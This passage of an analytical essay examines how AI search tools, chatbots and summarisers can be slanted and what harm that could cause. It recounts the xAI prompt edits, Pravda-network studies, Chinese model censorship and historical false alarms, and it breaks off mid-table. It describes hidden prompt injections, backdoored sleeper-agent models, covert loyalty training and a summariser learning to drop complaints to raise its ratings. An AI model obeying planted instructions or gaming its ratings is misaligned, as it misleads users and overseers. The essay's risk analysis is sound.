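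### Mistakes that nobody chose

Aral and colleagues recount a mistake that University of Washington researchers found in Google's AI search results. The answer claimed that women who had an abortion were four times as likely to develop an infection, but the study behind it had found the higher risk in women who did not have the abortion. The researchers caught the error by checking the study, which few readers of a summary would do.

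Soon after OpenAI launched its search tool, the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University asked it to identify the sources of 200 quotations and got confident wrong answers for 146. Such errors amount to a slant only if they hurt some publishers more than others. Hate-speech classifiers did show a slant when they flagged posts in African American dialect more often than other posts, and a ranker trained to increase engagement can lean towards angry posts. Researchers have to compare many cases to detect such a slant, and until they do, it reaches everyone the system serves.

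### What the owner decides

An owner can slant an intermediary through ordinary product decisions. Aral and colleagues found that in 2025 Google still showed no AI summaries in France, Turkey, Iran, China or Cuba. On most subjects, 92% of the summaries cited sources, but on Covid only 50% did, so people who asked about Covid more often got an answer with no links to check. The researchers found these differences by comparing Google's results across countries and subjects.

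None of this shows that Google wanted to favour a side. Legal caution might explain the missing countries, and a technical difference might explain the missing links. Google's preference for its own shopping service, for which the European Commission fined it in 2017, is a clearer case of deliberate slant.

Owners have less precise control over what a model writes. In February 2024, Google tried to make Gemini's pictures of people more diverse, but the model produced historically absurd ones, and Google suspended the feature after users shared them. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* notes that Grok, xAI's chatbot, often contradicted Elon Musk on immigration and transgender issues. Nolan (2025), in *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*, quotes a reply that included "Yes, Elon Musk amplifies disinformation." Retraining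 a model to express different views is slow and unpredictable, but a written instruction takes effect at once.

### One changed sentence

Chatbots usually work from a system prompt, which is a set of instructions that the company places before every conversation. Anyone who can edit it can change the answers for all users. In February 2025, somebody at xAI added an instruction for Grok to ignore sources that said Elon Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. The model only had to recognise such sources and leave them out, and readers would not have been able to tell from the answer that anything was missing.

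xAI allowed users to read the prompt, and several of them found the line and posted about it. Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of the company, said that an employee had made the change without asking anyone. He described the person as a former OpenAI employee who hadn't fully absorbed xAI's culture. According to Nolan, he also said that Musk had not been involved, and that the company reverted the change as soon as people pointed it out.

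For a few hours on May 14, Grok brought up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated questions on X. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025) gives the example of a baseball podcast that had asked about a player's statistics. xAI said in a statement quoted by IT-Online that an unauthorised change to the prompt had "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic". The change had bypassed the company's review process. xAI promised to publish its prompts on GitHub, add checks to stop employees from changing them without review, and have a team monitor Grok's answers day and night.

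xAI did not identify the person or disclose how the model had been changed, according to *xAI blames unnamed unauthorized employee for chatbot introducing white genocide into conversations*. Grok described the instruction to users, but language models can invent such details. Outsiders therefore have only xAI's word that an employee acted alone in either case. The same instruction would have had the same effect if the owner had ordered it, and only a reliable record of who approved each change could show who was responsible.

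Users noticed the February change because they could read the instruction, and the May change because it made Grok change the subject. An instruction that users can't read and that produces sensible answers could last much longer. Suppose an employee told a summariser to use the mildest wording its sources allowed whenever one party was involved in a scandal. Each summary would be defensible, so users would have no absurd reply to share. The May change might also have been harder to notice in a more capable model, which might have left South Africa out of its answer to a question about baseball.

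### Writing for the machine

People outside the company can't edit its prompt, but they can change what the system reads. Businesses have long paid specialists to raise their pages in search rankings, and a newer industry, generative engine optimisation, does the same for AI answers. Miller's *AI Manipulation* counts more than 50 such firms worldwide. Some write new pages for language models to find, while others work through sites such as Reddit, Quora and Wikipedia, which the models often use.

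Much of the effort to influence what models report is ordinary marketing, such as stating a price where a model will find it. It becomes deceptive when, for example, a consultant hired to promote a bus plan posts on three forums as a night-shift nurse who doesn't mind the change. A summariser that finds those posts and one objection from the union may report that most night workers approve. That summary reflects its sources accurately, so a model that was better at summarising would write the same thing.

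An author can also hide instructions in a page, in text that a model reads but visitors don't see. The model receives its instructions and the page as one stream of text, so it may obey a sentence it should only have summarised. In December 2024, *The Guardian* tested ChatGPT's search tool on a fake product page for a camera. When the page contained a hidden instruction to review the camera favourably, the answer was entirely positive, even if the page also included bad reviews. In July 2025, *Nikkei* reported hidden requests for praise in 17 research papers, evidently aimed at reviewers who use AI to read papers for them. Developers have since trained models to resist such instructions, with only partial success.

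States can use the same methods. Carl Miller and two colleagues at the British think tank Demos tested five models on 50 claims from the Foundation to Battle Injustice. Yevgeny Prigozhin, the late leader of the Wagner mercenary force, founded this fake human rights group, which is under American and EU sanctions. One claim was that Ukraine puts the bodies of dead soldiers in meat products. Of 3,000 responses, 16.6% endorsed the group's material, repeated it uncritically or treated it as a legitimate part of the debate (Nilsson-Julien, 2026, *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet*). Another 30.9% discussed the subject without mentioning the sanctions, and 52% rejected the claims in some way.

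OpenAI objected that the researchers had tested a model it had since retired, which had been available only to developers and not in ChatGPT. Mistral, a French company, also distinguished the raw model in the test from its finished product. The results may overstate what ordinary users of those products would see, but developers build other services on the raw models.

### The dispute over the Pravda network

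The best-known attempt to influence AI answers is the Pravda network, about 150 websites that republish Russian state media and pro-Kremlin bloggers in dozens of languages. The French agency Viginum exposed it in February 2024. The sites have very few readers, and one of the English ones averaged 955 visitors a month. This led researchers to suspect that the content was meant for machines, a tactic they call "LLM grooming".

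Two studies reached very different estimates of how often chatbots repeat false claims from a Moscow-based "news" network. NewsGuard's *A well-funded Moscow-based global ‘news’ network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025) found that they did so a third of the time. *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2025) found that they did so 5% of the time.

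| | NewsGuard | Alyukov and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbots | 10 | 4 |
| Questions | 15 false claims, each put in three ways | 13 prompts, each put to every chatbot eight times |
| Responses | 450 | 416 |
| Repeated or supported a false claim | 33.6% | 5.0% |
| Linked to a Pravda site | 12.4% | 8.2% |

The studies used different kinds of prompts. A third of NewsGuard's prompts asked about a claim neutrally, a third assumed that it was true, and a third tried to make the chatbot produce misinformation, sometimes with instructions for getting round its safeguards. The 151 bad responses didn't all come from those last 150 prompts, because four of the ten chatbots repeated a false story when NewsGuard simply asked whether Ukrainian fighters had burned an effigy of Trump. Alyukov and colleagues took five of their prompts from NewsGuard and wrote five about equally obscure claims, but the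 other three concerned claims that major news outlets had already debunked.

The studies also graded answers differently. NewsGuard counted a response as misinformation even if it repeated the claim with a caveat urging caution, while Alyukov and colleagues counted only responses that confirmed the claim. The results also depended on which chatbots were tested. Gemini supported false claims in 13.5% of its responses, while Copilot and Grok did so in 3.8% of theirs in the Swiss half of the test. NewsGuard published neither its full set of prompts nor results for each chatbot, so outsiders cannot work out how much each difference contributed.

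Counting links takes less judgement than deciding whether a response repeats a false claim, and the two studies' link figures are much closer. Excluding the two chatbots that never cite sources raises NewsGuard's share of responses with a Pravda link to 15.6%, about twice the other study's figure. NewsGuard's rate of repeated claims is almost seven times the other study's. Much of the disagreement therefore probably comes from how the researchers phrased the questions and graded the answers.

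Alyukov and colleagues attribute the links to data voids, subjects on which a search finds few reliable pages. All 34 links in their study appeared in answers to the ten narrow prompts, and Copilot produced almost all of them. Only four of those answers used the link to support the claim. They argue that if the network had successfully groomed the models, its pages would also have turned up in answers to broader questions.

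A small test by Andreyeva, in *Taming the Machines*, shows how a void can open and close. She asked four chatbots about a new story from the network claiming that investigators had found jewels stolen from the Louvre at the home of an associate of President Zelensky. Perplexity confirmed the story, but a week later called it an unverified rumour.

Voids don't fully absolve the network, because a site that publishes on everything will fill some gaps by accident. Alyukov and colleagues reply that a campaign aimed at gaps would concentrate on obscure subjects, whereas this one copies whatever Russian media publish. A false answer is equally false under either explanation, but the explanation affects how many people receive one. Suppose people ask chatbots a billion questions a day, and one in 100,000 falls into such a void. If 5% of the answers to those questions repeat a false claim, chatbots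 give 500 false answers a day, spread over many subjects. Neither study shows whether the 3.6 million articles have changed what models learn in training, since both mainly tested chatbots that can search the web.

### Sources that an AI can't reach

The mix of sources an AI reads can also become skewed without anyone planting material. Klonick and DiResta (2026), in *Invisible Source Skew*, note that paywalls, licensing deals and blocks on crawlers (programs that collect web pages) determine which sources a system can use. According to Promptwatch, a company that tracks AI citations, the discussion site Reddit supplied 3.83% of the citations in ChatGPT's search answers until early August 2026, but its share averaged 0.52% by the middle of the month. Nobody outside OpenAI knows why.

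Reddit's share had already fallen from about 10% to 2% in September 2025, around the time Google stopped automated tools from fetching 100 search results at once. Other analysts doubted that this change could explain the whole drop. Reddit has many first-hand accounts, including from people in chemotherapy, so a technical change at one company may have removed patients' experiences from the answers that another company's chatbot gives.

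AI systems can also keep using a source after it stops being updated. Grokipedia, an encyclopedia written by xAI's model, has apparently not updated an article since April 24, and more than 13,000 suggested corrections are stuck in its queue. By one independent estimate, AI systems have cited it about 356,000 times. Someone reading an answer based on it can't easily tell that the updates stopped months ago.

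Training data has similar gaps. In August, Google bid $10 million and won an auction for the internal records of the bankrupt Spirit Airlines, including about 100 million emails. The sale was not yet final when Klonick and DiResta wrote. Healthy companies don't sell their emails, so models may learn about office life disproportionately from failed businesses.

### Preferences learned in training

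Slanted training data can give a model a preference that nobody intended. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State media control influences large language models*, searched CulturaX, a public training dataset, for text that the Chinese state had scripted or selected. They found matches in 1.64% of the Chinese-language documents, about 41 times as many documents as came from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned political leaders and institutions, the share was between 3% and 24%.

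The researchers gave a small open model extra training on such articles. After 6,400 examples, it gave a more favourable answer about China's government than the original model almost 80% of the time. Other Chinese text had a similar but weaker effect. Across 37 countries, commercial models also described governments more favourably in the languages of countries with less press freedom. This is only a correlation, but it fits the training experiment. Waight and colleagues believe the influence has so far been unintentional, because governments wrote the material for human readers and AI companies then collected it from the web.

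Governments can also impose a preference directly. Since 2023, Chinese rules have required companies to keep AI services from producing content that threatens state power or national unity, and to pass a security assessment before releasing those services to the public. *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (Pan and Xu, 2026) tested nine models on 145 questions about Chinese politics, asking each question 100 times. When asked in Chinese, the four Chinese models refused between 10% and 60% of the questions, while the other five refused at most 2.8%. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize laureate, as a Japanese scientist. That could be censorship or an ordinary error, but either way the user may not notice it, whereas a refusal at least shows that something is missing.

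Training data alone probably doesn't explain the refusals. Each model refused more often in Chinese than in English, but that difference was much smaller than the one between Chinese and foreign models. The gap between the two groups also shrank on less sensitive questions. But Pan and Xu caution that their study can't prove the rules caused the refusals.

In *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) gave models identical political requests and changed only the country. Chinese models were substantially more likely to refuse when the request concerned China than when it concerned a foreign or fictional place, so general caution can't fully explain the refusals. A restriction that a company applies on its own servers affects only that company's service, but one in the model's parameters goes wherever people copy the model, including countries where Chinese rules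 don't apply.

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) describes how someone inside an AI company could secretly train a model to serve one person while it appeared to behave normally. If the company then used that model to build its successors, they might inherit the loyalty. The paper's argument concerns highly capable systems that could help a small group seize power, and nobody has publicly shown that a deployed model has such a loyalty.

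However, hidden conditional behaviour is technically possible. *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger et al., 2024) describes models trained to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert flaws when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not reliably remove the behaviour. A secretly loyal summariser would need less ability than these models, since it would only have to recognise one person's name and soften the criticism around it, without planning anything or understanding whom it served.

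### What stands in the way

In each of these cases except plain error, people supplied the skill or authority. An employee knew where the prompt was, an optimisation firm knew what models tend to cite, and officials decided which subjects were forbidden. The AI only had to recognise a topic, a name or a kind of source and apply the rule, which a modestly capable system can do. A more capable model may detect a planted page, but it will also follow a bad instruction more smoothly.

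Several things make bending an intermediary harder than this suggests. Employees leak, as Meta's did during the Brazilian election, and a slant that needs many people's cooperation has many possible leakers. Competitors also have reason to draw attention to a scandal. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* describes how Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, publicly mocked Grok's replies in May 2025. Some developers filter their sources. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes a language model whose makers excluded the Pravda network from its training data. Blocking sites has limits, though, because only 12% of the Chinese state text that Waight and colleagues matched came from known government or news sites, and the rest had spread elsewhere.

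Commercial pressure works best against a slant that makes the product worse. When xAI's chatbot answered baseball questions with South African politics, it was useless, so xAI had every reason to fix it quickly. But a company whose chatbot omits some critical sources may lose no customers. The financial loss can even fall on another company, as when ChatGPT cited Reddit less in 2025 and Reddit's share price dropped by more than 10%.

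Leaks and complaints also expose some kinds of slant more easily than others. An insider who acts alone has no accomplices who might leak, and users have nothing to screenshot when a model leaves out a source. Competition helps only if the competitors are free to answer differently. In China, the government blocked ChatGPT in early 2023 and applies the same content rules to every domestic service, so a user who suspects that one chatbot is leaving something out may find the same omission in the next.

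## Could influence from position lead to catastrophe?

Nobody has shown that an AI intermediary has caused a catastrophe, meaning an event that kills very large numbers of people or permanently ends a society's ability to govern itself. But people in authority have put nuclear bombers on alert and helped send innocent people to prison because they relied on reports from machines far simpler than today's AI. The harm stayed small in the nuclear cases because officers could check a second source within minutes, which the people who went to prison did not have.

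### False missile warnings

NORAD, the joint American and Canadian command that watches for missile attacks, gathers data from satellites and radars and sends its assessment to other command posts. On November 9, 1979, its screens showed a full-scale Soviet attack, which the National Security Archive puts at 1,400 missiles. The Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), which draws on declassified documents, explains that software simulating an attack had somehow passed from a test into the live display. *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* (Wright, 2015) explains that the picture had all the signs of a real attack and appeared at several command centres at once. Ten fighters and the president's emergency command aircraft took off, though the president was not aboard. The alert ended after officers found that the satellites and radars had detected no launches.

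During one of the false alarms of that period, an aide woke Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, to say that 250 missiles were on their way. A second call raised the number to 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute from telephoning Carter when he learned in a third call that other warning systems had detected nothing. Carter would have had three to seven minutes to decide whether to retaliate. The 2012 account dates these calls to November 1979, while Kimball (2019) dates them to June 1980.

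A failing 46-cent chip caused the June 1980 alarms. NORAD constantly sent the other command posts a message to confirm that the lines were working. This message had the same format as a real warning, with zeros for the number of missiles, and the chip turned some of the zeros into twos. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, a report by US senators Hart and Goldwater (1980), explains that the chip was in the equipment that put NORAD's findings into messages. The sensors and the analysis were therefore correct, and only the intermediary that passed the findings to readers had failed.

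*Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (Podvig, 2023) reconstructs the events of June 3 from several accounts that partly disagree. Strategic Air Command (SAC) was in charge of American nuclear bombers and land-based missiles.

| Time (a.m.) | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:25 | SAC's screen shows 2 missiles launched from submarines, then 200 |
| 2:27 | SAC orders bomber crews to board and start their engines |
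| 2:28 | NORAD reports that no sensor has detected anything |
| 2:31 | SAC's screen shows 2,020 land-based missiles |
| 2:37 | The Pentagon's screen shows 200 missiles launched from submarines |
| 2:49 | A Pentagon duty officer calls a conference of senior commanders |
| 2:51 | The Pacific Command's airborne command post takes off |
| 2:58 | SAC ends its alert |

At one point, a screen showed 220 missiles that had supposedly already landed. Hart and Goldwater report that all the command posts concluded within minutes that the data were wrong, because the sensors had detected nothing, the numbers followed no pattern that a real attack would produce, and different posts were seeing different numbers. Officers could check what the sensors had detected because the satellites and some of the radars sent data straight to each post as well as to NORAD. They also had plenty of practice, since the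 command posts held 3,703 routine conferences about unusual signals and changes to the sensors in the 18 months to the end of June 1980, or nearly seven a day.

The senators concluded that the United States had not come close to nuclear war, and that the people in the system had corrected the machine's error. Podvig is less reassured. NORAD had judged the warning false by 2:40, yet the duty officer brought in senior commanders nine minutes later. The senators say he wanted to make sure everyone knew there was no threat, an explanation Podvig finds too generous. Three days later, NORAD ran the same equipment to reproduce the fault, and when false missiles appeared, SAC sent its crews to their aircraft again.

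Starting a bomber's engines is easy to reverse, so neither alert shows that anyone was about to launch a weapon. But officers acted on the processed display even though their direct data contradicted it. Podvig suggests that an AI-written assessment might be harder to dismiss than a row of strange numbers. A telephone call to NORAD would not settle the matter if nobody there knew how the AI had reached its conclusion. Even in 1980, NORAD had no display showing what it was sending to the other posts.

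The Soviet false alarm of September 26, 1983, occurred because a satellite warning system mistook sunlight glinting off the tops of clouds for missile launches (Smithsonian Magazine's *Man Who Saved the World From Nuclear Annihilation Dies at 77*). The system reported one missile and then four more. According to Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm*, Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged the warning false because a real American attack would have used far more than five missiles, he distrusted the satellites, and the ground radars showed nothing. Despite popular accounts, Petrov probably didn't prevent a war single-handedly, because several command centres above his would have assessed the alarm, and Soviet plans at the time called for retaliation only after nuclear explosions on Soviet soil.

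Commanders might have done more in response to these false warnings if they had come during a political crisis or coincided with a Soviet missile test, the political scientist Scott Sagan has argued, according to a summary by the National Security Archive. After June 1980, NORAD changed the format of its test message and began to monitor what it sent. SAC told its duty officers to compare NORAD's warnings with the direct data under most conditions. The Joint Chiefs of Staff ordered commanders to confirm computer-generated threats before moving forces, according to a document published by the National Security Archive. But the congressional audit agency GAO found in 1985 that the false warnings had continued.

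### Sixteen years of false accounts

From 1999, the UK Post Office used a computer system called Horizon to keep its branches' accounts. Most branches were run by subpostmasters, self-employed people who had to cover any shortfall. Horizon sometimes showed shortfalls that did not exist, and the Post Office prosecuted subpostmasters for theft, fraud or false accounting. In *Josephine Hamilton and Others v Post Office Limited* (2021), the Court of Appeal considered the cases of 42 people whom the Post Office had prosecuted between 2003 and 2013, and quashed the convictions of 39 of them.

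English courts presume that a machine was working properly unless there is evidence that it wasn't. *Computer says guilty* (Green, 2023) points out that a 1984 law had reversed this presumption for computers, so the prosecution had to show that the computer was working. Parliament repealed that rule in 1999, the year the wrongful convictions based on Horizon began. Subpostmasters then had to produce evidence of a fault in a system that only the Post Office and its supplier could inspect. *English law's evidential presumption that computer systems are reliable* (Marshall, 2020) reports that the Post Office did not disclose hundreds of thousands of error records until 2019.

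The Independent reports that about 10,000 people were eligible for compensation when the public inquiry published the first volume of its report in 2025. The inquiry's chairman, Sir Wyn Williams, saw a real possibility that Horizon had contributed to 13 suicides. But the software was only partly to blame for the harm. According to the Morning Star's *Post Office Horizon scandal* (2025), Williams found that senior people at the Post Office knew of the bugs but "maintained the fiction that its data was always accurate".

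NORAD's false warning in June 1980 lasted 33 minutes, while errors in Horizon, the Post Office's accounting system, led to wrongful convictions for 16 years. The nuclear officers had other data to check and wanted to know whether the warning was false. The subpostmasters had no independent record of the transactions, and the Post Office, which could have checked, had reasons not to. Neither case suggests that a more capable system would have done more damage.

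### Summaries for leaders

An intermediary with only a few readers could contribute to a catastrophe if those readers command armies. Suppose an intelligence report says that a rival state is preparing an attack, but notes that the claim comes from one unreliable informant. An AI summarizes the report and leaves out the warning about the informant. The president reads only the summary, hears nothing about the informant from advisers, and orders a strike that starts a war.

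People have made similar mistakes without AI. In October 2002, American intelligence agencies published a short public version of their secret estimate of Iraq's weapons. A Senate committee later found that the public version misrepresented the agencies' views by leaving out caveats. Members of Congress could read the full secret estimate before voting to authorise war, but *The Washington Post* reported in 2004 that no more than six senators and a handful of representatives had read beyond its five-page summary. The summary alone didn't cause the war, which the administration had many reasons to want.

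Tests of AI summaries for governments have used much less dramatic documents. In early 2024, the Australian financial regulator ASIC had a language model and its own staff summarise submissions to a parliamentary inquiry. Reviewers, who hadn't been told that AI had written some of the summaries, gave the human ones 81% of the available points and the AI ones 47%. The model, Llama 2, was weak even then, so current models would probably do much better. In 2025, the UK government reported that its tool Consult had sorted more than 2,000 responses to a Scottish consultation on cosmetic procedures by theme, with results close to those of officials.

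A tool can agree closely with a careful human overall and still get rare views wrong. If it sorted the councillor's 400 emails about the bus plan and misclassified only the 11 from the night-shift workers, it would agree with the human on 97% of them. *Fair Abstractive Summarization of Diverse Perspectives* (Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tested whether summaries represent different groups in proportion to the source material. Summaries by language models often failed to do so, but so did the human-written ones used for comparison. An AI may therefore represent minority views no worse than the human summariser it replaces, although one tool used by every department would make the same omissions everywhere.

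AI may also force governments to rely on such tools. Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems* that agencies can cope with public comments partly because writing one takes effort. Language models remove most of that effort. If a consultation draws 200,000 plausible letters instead of 400, officials will need software to choose which ones they read, and its errors will affect whose objections they hear. Even without AI, activists sent so many records requests after the 2020 US election that places such as Maricopa County, Arizona, had to divert staff from running elections.

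The least plausible part of the scenario is that nobody tells the leader what the summary left out. Suppose a leader gets 1,000 AI summaries a year, and 2% of them omit a vital caveat. If aides who have read the originals catch 95% of these omissions, one a year gets through. If the aides read the same summaries and catch only half, ten get through. Most of those would concern reversible decisions, and a leader about to start a war would normally hear from many people first. Researchers have measured how often summaries omit things, but estimates of how often advisers catch the omissions, and of the chance that one leads to disaster, are still guesses.

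### Taking power or keeping it

A group that controlled a dominant search engine, feed or chatbot could try to use it to take power. It would have to slant the results without anyone proving it, shift enough votes to win, and then use its new authority to weaken the courts, the press and its rivals. Shifting enough votes is the weakest step. Going by the voting experiment in India, a biased ranking could change a winning margin by at most about 0.6 percentage points. That could decide a very close election, but the group would win only an ordinary term in office, with the courts and the opposition still in place.

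Keeping power is easier, because a government can also silence other sources. The best evidence of how much a government values control of the media comes from Peru in the 1990s. Vladimiro Montesinos, the head of the intelligence service, kept records of the bribes he paid to judges, politicians and the owners of television channels. *How to Subvert Democracy* (McMillan and Zoido, 2004) uses these records to show that he typically paid the owner of a channel about a hundred times as much as he paid a politician, which suggests that he feared television far more than parliament.

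Vladimiro Montesinos, Peru's intelligence chief, had bought off the country's main television channels but not a small cable channel with few subscribers. In September 2000, that channel broadcast a video of him bribing a member of Congress. The other channels had to cover the story, and the government fell within months. A group that relied on one dominant AI intermediary would have the same weakness, since a single credible leak elsewhere could undo years of slanted information. China's government largely avoids this problem by controlling content and blocking foreign services, but it already had the police and courts to enforce those rules.

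*A polycrisis threat model for AI* (Bales, 2025) describes a broader path to extreme concentration of power. On this path, a few people or countries get most of the benefits of AI, autonomous weapons and surveillance make rulers harder to resist, and disinformation makes it harder for institutions to organise against them. Control of information is only one part, and the other parts require AI that is much more capable than a summariser. There are historical precedents for a modestly capable intermediary helping an existing regime last longer, but the scenario in which it brings a new regime to power is supported only by argument.

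### One error for everyone

Suppose 11 advisers each look into a question and vote on the answer, and each has a 10% chance of being wrong. If their errors are independent, a majority is wrong only about once in 3,400 votes:

P(at least 6 of 11 wrong) = Σ (k = 6 to 11) C(11, k) × 0.1ᵏ × 0.9¹¹⁻ᵏ ≈ 0.03%

Here C(11, k) is the number of ways to choose which k advisers are wrong. If all 11 instead repeat the same AI summary, and that summary is wrong 10% of the time, the majority is also wrong 10% of the time. The average number of mistaken advisers is 1.1 in both cases, so a study that measured only how often individuals are misled would find no difference.

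The risk rises sharply even if most of the advisers still work independently.

| Advisers who rely on the same summary | Chance that a majority is wrong |
|---|---|
| None | 0.03% |
| 3 of 11 | 0.4% |
| 5 of 11 | 4.7% |
| 6 or more | 10% |

If five members of a group of eleven rely on a summary that is wrong, only one of the other six has to make a mistake for the majority to be wrong.

A more accurate summary reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. If the shared summary were wrong only 1% of the time, each adviser would make a tenth as many mistakes as before. Yet the majority would also be wrong 1% of the time, about 34 times as often as with independent advisers who each make ten times as many mistakes. The accurate shared tool is clearly better for thousands of separate decisions, such as patients looking up their own medicines, but independent advisers may be safer when a group makes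 a single decision that it can't reverse.

The Marquis de Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785 showed that a group of independent judges can be more accurate than any one of them. Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *Safe Models Do Not Guarantee Safe Societies* that real voters were never fully independent, because they read the same newspapers and see the same events. They argue that AI will correlate people's errors more than the press did, because people use assistants all day for work, personal decisions and casual questions. An assistant's mistakes are also harder for rivals to challenge in public than a newspaper's, because each user receives them in private.

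Using different AI products gives limited protection against errors because models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim et al., 2025) found that on one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. More accurate models had more closely correlated errors, even when different companies had built them. A government that compared the output of three summarisers would still catch some mistakes, but fewer than if their errors were independent.

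The false missile warnings show how shared errors can look like confirmation. In November 1979, the same simulated attack appeared on several screens, which made it more convincing, although all the screens took it from one source. In June 1980, the faulty chip sent different numbers to different command posts, and the disagreement helped expose the fault. Mathematically, agreement is weaker evidence when the sources share errors, and researchers have measured how correlated different models' errors are. But nobody has measured how often officials who seem to agree independently have read the same AI summary, so the evidence only partly supports this scenario.

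### Losing the ability to notice mistakes

In the slowest scenario, intermediaries gradually make it harder for a society to see that something is going wrong, until it can no longer correct the problem, even though no single error is disastrous. Paul Christiano described an early version in *What failure looks like* (2019). He expected machine learning to become very good at achieving whatever people can measure, while what they want is often harder to measure. For example, a council might train its consultation tool on officials' ratings of its summaries. The tool could learn to leave out awkward complaints, which would raise the ratings but leave officials less informed.

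*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies, cultures and governments serve people partly because they need people as workers, consumers, taxpayers and soldiers. As AI takes over those roles, institutions would have less reason to respond to human wishes, and people would lose influence without any sudden seizure of power. Critics answer that people who saw this happening could vote against it, or ask AI systems that served them well to protect their interests. Others dispute the starting point, saying that institutions already serve most people badly and that public understanding was declining before AI. The bigger difficulty in applying this argument to weak intermediaries is that a program that can only condense text can't replace most workers or soldiers, though it could stop people from noticing that their influence was shrinking.

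Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues rely less on future capabilities. They describe seven ways AI could weaken democratic institutions and argue that all seven are already visible to some degree.

| Threat | What would go wrong |
|---|---|
| Belief homogenization | People who use similar models describe problems in the same few ways |
| Belief reinforcement | Personalised assistants confirm what each user already thinks |
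| Congested bureaucracy | Agencies receive more letters and appeals than they can read |
| Epistemic flood | False material becomes much cheaper to produce than to check |
| Unauditable authority | Officials and courts can't examine how AI made so many decisions |
| Normative centralization | Governments adopt the values that a company built into its model |
| Power concentration | Rulers need citizens' work and cooperation less |

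The first two could happen through an intermediary that only repeats or selects information. A flood of letters or false posts makes intermediaries more important because people need a filter. Power concentration depends much more on what AI can do. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues support the individual threats with examples and experiments, but their claim that the threats together could prevent a society from governing itself rests on argument.

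Bales argues that AI will cause several kinds of harm, that they will make one another much worse, and that together they could destroy humanity's long-term potential. Disinformation matters in his account mainly because it could leave people unable to agree on what their problems are. Suppose a society normally spots 95 out of 100 emerging dangers in time, and worse information lowers that to 80. It would then miss four times as many dangers, including ones that have nothing to do with AI.

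Bales assumes that AI rapidly becomes more sophisticated, and he deliberately leaves out its possible benefits, such as better defences against cyberattacks. He claims only that such a catastrophe is plausible enough to study. Most of the routes to catastrophe he describes need very capable AI, but he also mentions that a weakened society might cope worse with a pandemic or a nuclear crisis. That route could begin with quite simple intermediaries. It is very hard to test, because nobody has a good measure of how well a society notices and corrects its mistakes, and there are few comparable historical cases.

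Given the lack of evidence, policymakers face what the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls an "evidence dilemma". They may lock in useless rules if they act too early and leave society exposed if they wait for proof. The dilemma is especially difficult in this scenario because a society that could no longer notice its mistakes would also be bad at collecting that proof.

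### Reasons for doubt

Sceptics can point out that attempts to change people's political views usually achieve little. Joshua Kalla and David Broockman reviewed 40 field experiments on American election campaigns in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (2018) and added nine of their own. Their best estimate of the average effect on people's choice of candidate was zero. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues themselves accept that the media mostly reinforce existing views and that fears about filter bubbles have been overstated. Experiments with search rankings and feeds have found some larger effects, but mainly on unfamiliar candidates and new issues.

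This is good evidence against the idea that a slanted intermediary could turn a whole population towards a dictator, but weaker evidence against the other scenarios. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues argue that the media influence which problems people think about, and how they describe them, more than which side they take. If a president never hears that an informant is unreliable, nobody has persuaded the president of anything, so an experiment on voters can't show how likely this is.

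Rival sources of information are another reason to doubt that this influence would lead to catastrophe. Few people rely on AI alone for news, and most leaders have advisers, foreign allies and newspapers. A second source ended all the missile alarms, and a small cable channel brought down Montesinos. But a rival source helps only if it is independent, if someone consults it in time, and if people in authority will listen. The Post Office did not listen to the subpostmasters who told it for years that its figures were wrong.

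Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a more general case against catastrophe in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to change society over decades, as electricity did, because organisations are slow to adopt new tools for important work. That would give people time to find and fix many failures before the stakes became very high. But they argue that if AI is a normal technology, risks such as inequality, a weaker press and democratic decline matter more than the risk of AI escaping human control. Slow adoption also didn't protect the subpostmasters, since Horizon's errors continued long after the system had become a routine part of the business.

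Sceptics can also point out that leaders have always depended on aides who are tired, biased or afraid to bring bad news. An AI summariser that replaces these aides and drops fewer caveats than they do would make a mistaken war less likely, as long as it doesn't also remove the variety that comes from having many aides.

The last objection is that catastrophe requires capability as well as position, but the capability doesn't have to be in the intermediary. In November 1979, the attack on the screens looked real because people had written a realistic simulation, and the weapons that might have answered it already existed. The display only had to show the simulation to people who had a few minutes to decide. There is still a strong reason to worry more about capable systems in the same positions. A filter can't build a weapon, arrest an opponent or change its plan when somebody discovers it.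 The chip in June 1980 produced nonsense that officers soon recognised, while a capable and hostile system could have shown them a convincing attack and adjusted it as they checked.

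## How can anyone tell whether an intermediary favours a side?

In June 1980, officers could compare the false warnings with what the satellites and radars had detected. Nobody has an equivalent record of what an unslanted search page or summary would contain. An auditor, who tests an intermediary's outputs from outside the team that runs it, must first choose a baseline, and that choice can determine whether the audit finds a slant. The auditor then needs a way to collect what people see, and a large enough sample to tell a slant from chance.

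### Slanted compared with what?

The table applies five baselines to the councillor's half-page summary of 400 emails about the bus plan, 60% of which opposed it.

| Baseline | What a fair summary would do | Where it goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Equal time | Give each side half the space | Makes a fringe view look as strong as its rival |
| Spread of sources | Give opponents 60% of the space | Rewards whichever side sends more messages |
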